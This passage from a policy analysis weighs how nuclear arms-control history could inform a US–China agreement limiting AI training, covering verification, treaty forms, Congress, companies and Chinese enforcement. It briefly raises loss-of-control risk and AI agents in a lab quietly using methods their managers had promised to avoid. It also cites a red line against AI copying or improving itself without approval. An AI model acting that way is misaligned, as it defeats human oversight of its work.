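Nuclear diplomacy moved slowly compared with AI development. The first limits on long-range missiles came nearly 27 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Additional Protocol came 40 years after the IAEA was founded. The gap between the best American and Chinese models is only about seven months. Negotiators would need to agree faster than their predecessors, or write rules that officials could update without a new treaty.

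The nuclear analogy works best for chips and data centres. Belfield reports that each of the internationally controlled nuclear goods with civilian uses has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. In 2024 he expected that a single training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Such a site would be very hard to hide. But he accepts that his proposals would be much weaker if developers no longer needed so much compute or could spread training over many sites.

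Even visible chips lack some of the features that help nuclear inspectors. Equipment that enriches uranium scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect and analyse, whereas a training run leaves nothing similar. Baker also found no nuclear precedent for working out what software a computer was running, so experience with uranium helps more with counting chips than with learning what people do with them.

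A final difference is that AI might be dangerous even to a careful and peaceful owner. Nuclear weapons can explode by accident, but they do not pursue goals of their own. The risk of losing control of AI gives both countries another reason for restraint. Fallout from nuclear tests gave the superpowers a similar but weaker reason. But in 1963 scientists could measure the fallout, and people knew what a bomb had done to Hiroshima. Experts still disagree about the danger from AI, and Hatz lists this disagreement among the most common objections to the analogy.

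These differences matter more for some kinds of AI than for others. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests a nuclear-style system for AI that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, it suggests drawing on the rules for genetic engineering. Training in a huge data centre fits the nuclear approach fairly well. A published AI model that helped people design a pathogen would be closer to biology, where inspectors would have to monitor a great many small laboratories.

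Baker argues that governments could reduce the problems of checking large-scale training to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled. They would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. He thinks inspections would probably cost about the same as nuclear ones or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, far less than the cost of a frontier data centre.

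He did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, which had an interest in the rules, though he did not claim to represent the company's views. His conclusion also depends on technology that was still unfinished when he and his co-authors reviewed it in 2025, and nuclear history cannot show that this technology will work, even if it can make inspections look politically possible.

### Which lessons rest on several cases

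The best-supported lesson is that governments can start with weak checks and strengthen them later. The United States and the Soviet Union first monitored each other by satellite, then allowed inspections of medium-range missiles and finally of long-range ones. The IAEA first inspected research reactors, then all declared nuclear sites, and later secret ones. Baker found that all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. Exchanging data-centre locations, as Barnett suggests, could therefore be a useful start for AI. But governments may trust the weak checks for too long, as they did in Iraq.

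Several agreements also exempted what the most powerful parties most wanted to keep. The test ban allowed underground tests, SALT I allowed more warheads, and the NPT let five countries keep nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing might likewise limit public releases of AI while exempting their armed forces. Such a deal could still prevent some accidents and misuse, but it would do little to stop a military race.

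The evidence that rivals need to be roughly equal to reach an agreement is more mixed. The Baruch Plan failed when only the United States had the bomb, SALT I came after the Soviet Union had caught up, and China refuses nuclear limits while it is behind. But the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and Gorbachev accepted this because he wanted a different relationship. Equality may therefore help, but it isn't required when a leader has other priorities.

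A frightening event can also make agreement easier. The hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme led to stronger inspections. But the Baruch Plan failed even though the bombing of Hiroshima had been more shocking than either event. Governments could prepare for an AI disaster by working out inspection methods in advance, since public alarm may fade before negotiators can design them.

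Some popular lessons rest on much less evidence. The claim that a ban without inspectors invites large-scale cheating comes mainly from the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Moscow Treaty is evidence against it. The idea that countries will accept inspections in return for benefits depends heavily on the NPT, most of whose members were not trying to build a bomb. The INF Treaty, START I and New START show that inspectors can work near military secrets, but they involved the same two countries and built on one another, so they are not three independent tests.

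All these lessons also come from a selected sample. Governments tend to sign treaties that they expect to keep and can check, so the treaties that survive may make arms control look easier than it is. In fact, Coe and Vaynman find that rivals seldom limit their weapons at all. Any cheating that nobody discovered would also be missing from the record.

Baker reports that the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, but few countries have tried to defeat them. Only one attempt to cheat the Additional Protocol is known, so a system that caught half of all cheats would have an even chance of the same perfect record. The worldwide network of sensors for nuclear tests has a stronger record. It detected all six of North Korea's known explosions, which a system that caught only half would have had a one-in-64 chance of doing. But North Korea announced its tests, and a government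 training a forbidden AI model would try to hide it.

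## Who can commit each country, and for how long

In an interview broadcast on 8 November 2026, Trump said that whatever Xi says is law in China, while his own word is strong but not quite at that level (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). Trump can sign an AI agreement, but Congress could refuse to support it, companies could challenge it in court, and his successor could abandon it after January 2029. Xi faces few such obstacles, but he could also drop a commitment without asking anyone, and foreigners would struggle to tell whether Chinese officials and companies were keeping it.

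### What a president can promise

The United States can make an agreement in four main ways:

| Form | Who must approve it | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | ABM Treaty, 1972 |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in each house | SALT I, 1972 |
| Executive agreement made by the president alone | The president | US–Soviet hotline, 1963 |
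| Political understanding, with no legal force | The president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions is a political understanding, and the promise to set up an incident channel appears to be one too. An ambitious agreement would be harder to make as a political understanding. Under a 1961 law, a president needs a treaty or an act of Congress to commit the country to limiting its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. The law would probably apply to a limit on AI training that covered the Pentagon, but it is unclear whether it would apply to one that covered only private companies.

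None of these forms reliably stops a later president from leaving. In 1979 Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent, and the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress. But some agreements are politically easier to leave than others. While Barack Obama was negotiating with Iran in 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump withdrew from the resulting deal in 2018.

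Congress can try to make withdrawal harder. A 2023 law bars the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and Congress could set the same condition for an AI agreement. No court has decided whether such a condition is constitutional.

An agreement can also last without ratification. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Ronald Reagan called it "fatally flawed" but broadly kept to its limits until 1986, because the Soviet Union could have added weapons faster without them. A president who disliked an AI agreement might likewise keep to it if they expected China to gain more from its collapse.

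### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will have at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). If all 100 senators voted and every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would still need up to 13 Republican votes to reach the required two-thirds. To override a veto, Democrats would need as many Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans. Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, but Giella describes AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties (2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

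Several bills awaiting the new Congress could help a president keep a promise to China, though their sponsors wrote them for other reasons. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026. The act would require independent audits and make developers file the AI incident reports that the incident channel needs.

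The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", which would give the government a clear legal way to stop a training run. But the power would apply only to models that pose such a risk, so a company whose model seemed safe could argue that the secretary could not stop it merely because the US had agreed a limit with China. A law meant to carry out an agreement would have to explicitly authorise the government to enforce the agreed limit.

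The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House, goes further. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until the federal government had set up an agency to protect the public, regardless of what China did. Such a law might reassure Beijing, but American negotiators would have less to offer in return for Chinese restraint because Congress would have already restricted American development.

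Congress could also limit what a president can offer China. Crowell & Moring think it may restrict exports of AI chips before the old session ends. If a law fixed the controls in place, a president would need Congress's approval to relax one in return for a Chinese limit on AI, and that would be a difficult vote. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in early December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid fears that his conduct could have let powerful chips reach China.

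Many of the politicians who most want limits on AI belong to a party that also distrusts chip sales to China. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *Democrats win control of US Congress* (2026) attributed the result to a "pendulum effect" in American politics. A Chinese negotiator who expects power to shift back has reason to prefer benefits that China can receive before 2029.

### Companies that would have to comply

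Private companies own the American systems that an agreement would limit. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who ordered companies to stop training models without clear permission from Congress might lose in court for the same reason.

Some companies say they want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined the call. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down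 alone, so an agreement that also bound their Chinese rivals could help them.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang and the heads of Google and Meta. AP notes that it is voluntary, so a company that dropped the promised safety audits would risk embarrassment but break no law. The accord could still help an agreement with China, because auditors already working inside a lab could also check whether it was keeping to a training limit.

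Even a company that intends to comply might fail to. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If AI agents did most of a laboratory's research, its managers might not notice an agent using a method they had promised to avoid.

### How firmly Beijing can commit

In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties, and in practice it follows the Communist Party's leadership. Xi Jinping heads the party, the state and the armed forces, and has had no term limit as president since 2018. If he accepted a limit on AI, no Chinese court or opposition party would overturn it.

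Getting the whole state to follow Xi is harder. The trade team that handles the AI dialogue does not run the agencies that would enforce a limit. The Cyberspace Administration regulates public AI services, the industry ministry promotes the technology, and the armed forces answer to a commission that Xi chairs. In January 2011 the air force tested a new stealth fighter while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing. Gates said that China's civilian leaders had seemed surprised. Xi has tightened control since then, but an AI agreement that covered the military would still need his explicit order.

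Chinese companies are also pursuing superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards it backed by more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues note that opponents of an American moratorium cite this plan as evidence for their case. The party could probably stop him. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. But the party's willingness to stop a project that could put China ahead matters more than its ability to do so. Beijing has not taken up the American executives' call to slow down.

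A promise from Xi can also weaken over time. In September 2015 he and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its companies. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, but found that the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement, which had no inspectors and no way to settle such a dispute.

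### How outsiders could tell whether China enforces a rule

Since August 2023 China has required companies to assess the security of many public AI services and register them with the authorities, so Trump's claim, quoted in Financial Express, that "China has no guardrails" is wrong. Foreigners can read the published lists of registered services and test the products. But much of the system concerns what services tell the public, and it exempts models that companies do not offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore follow all these rules while training a dangerous model for internal use.

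Published penalties are another sign of enforcement. In 2022 China's Cyberspace Administration fined Didi, a ride-hailing company, about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws. A comparable fine for an unreported training run would be fairly convincing evidence of enforcement, because Beijing would be hurting a company it wants to succeed. A lack of fines would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that companies complied or that regulators didn't check.

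The best evidence comes from emissions that outsiders can measure for themselves. China had agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop making CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions were rising again, and in 2019 a team using air samples from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then raided factories, and emissions fell. Beijing may well have wanted the ban to work, but it had missed or tolerated local cheating until foreign measurements exposed it. Foreigners would need inspectors or monitoring devices to learn as much about compliance with an AI rule.

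### What the two publics want

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Roussel and colleagues cite a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey in which the same share opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports its finding.

In an NBC News exit poll, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result does not separate voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, many of which would not regulate the AI models themselves.

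The Chinese public seems more hopeful. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Some respondents may also have hesitated to criticise a technology their government promotes. The answers are weak evidence of attitudes to superintelligence, because the question was about products and services.

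None of these polls asked whether people would support an agreement with the rival. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a treaty with China, or stricter American rules and no dealings with Beijing. In the April 2026 survey, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead. That comes closer, but it still measures support for domestic rules. Pollsters could find out more by describing a specific bargain, such as equal limits on AI training, with Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and asking again after mentioning that China might cheat.

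Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so public opinion would probably constrain them less than a worried public constrains Congress. A public that is hopeful about AI would also put little pressure on them to slow down.

### Whether a hawk could do better

Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism before he visited Mao Zedong in 1972. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz, 2005) uses a formal model to explain why such leaders may have an advantage in approaching a rival. In the model, a government decides whether to risk a friendly step towards a rival that might exploit it, and voters then decide whether to keep the government. The voters are unsure how much their leader wants peace for its own sake.

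If a dove (a leader known for favouring conciliation) offers to cooperate and the rival exploits the offer, voters conclude that he was too trusting and may remove him. A moderate hawk who makes the same offer looks more reasonable than voters had feared, so he loses less if it fails. An extreme hawk makes no offer, because he would rather compete even with a rival willing to cooperate.

An invented example shows how this can outweigh a dove's greater desire for peace. Suppose success is worth 6 to a dove and 4 to a moderate hawk, while failure is worth −12 to the dove, mostly because of a lost election, and −4 to the hawk. The dove should make the offer only if he thinks it has at least a 12/18, or 67 per cent, chance of success, while the hawk needs only 4/8, or 50 per cent.

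Cooperation may also last longer if a hawk starts it, because the more dovish opponents who might replace him already favour the agreement. A hawkish successor may withdraw from an agreement that a dove signed, as happened with the Iran deal.

Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested part of this argument in survey experiments on Americans (*Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, 2019). Hawkish presidents did have an advantage when they sought better relations with an enemy, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate. The presidents were hypothetical, so respondents had no history with them.

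Trump resembles a hawk in some ways. He says that whoever wins the AI race wins in general, and few voters would suspect him of caring too much about global rules. But his statements leave it unclear whether he is the moderate kind:

- On 14 September 2026 he said that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). The same month, he called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax".
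- On 8 November, when he accepted guardrails that would not cost the United States its lead, he also said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety, Lautier reports.

Other parts of the model fit badly. Trump cannot run for president again, so a failed agreement would hurt his party more than him. He could therefore take more risks, but Republicans who must face voters have less reason to follow him. Some conservatives are already wary. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, criticises the idea of using arms sales to Taiwan as a bargaining chip and advises officials to be sceptical of AI guardrails that nobody can verify or enforce. If Trump's own side comes to see him as soft on China, he loses the advantage he has as a hawk.

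The model also ranks leaders on a single scale from dove to hawk, but AI politics in 2026 has at least two dimensions, toughness on China and caution about AI. Many Democrats are both tough on China and cautious about AI, so they might keep a Trump agreement because it slowed AI, or attack it because it relaxed chip controls. An agreement that limited training without selling China more chips would be easier for both US parties to keep, though it would offer Beijing less.

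### Ways to outlast a change of leader

Domestic law looks like the strongest protection, because a new president cannot repeal it alone, though he can decline to enforce it. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, but he would have needed Congress to remove a statute. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Chinese law is weaker protection than American law, since the Communist Party can change or ignore it.

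Standing technical bodies can preserve contacts and expertise. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials discussed suspected violations in private. It kept meeting through several changes of leader. A new government may keep such a body but change its purpose. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it a greater role in protecting American competitiveness. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions with no regulatory powers.

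Scientists can keep talking when officials stop. From 1957, American and Soviet scientists discussed test bans and missile defences at the Pugwash conferences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defences could make an arms race worse, but the Soviet Union accepted limits on them in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the contacts between scientists helped change Soviet minds.

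The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Officials could later start from that wording to define a forbidden system.

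Scientists cannot commit their governments, and those who attend meetings between US and Chinese scientists tend to be already worried about AI. Either government can also restrict their travel or accuse them of giving away secrets. The meetings are probably most useful before an agreement, when officials need ideas that neither government has to take responsibility for, and after a breakdown, when they need someone who still knows the people on the other side.

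Benefits that end if a country withdraws give its new leader a reason to stay in the agreement, even if he dislikes it. Access to American models could work this way. But China may refuse a benefit that Washington can cut off for other reasons. Harding cites a report from July 2026 that China's purchase of Boeing aircraft, agreed two months earlier, was falling apart because Beijing feared depending on support that the United States could later restrict. Beijing might find it easier to accept a benefit that both countries would lose together, such as warnings of AI accidents. But a leader who expected to win the race would not give up much by losing those warnings.
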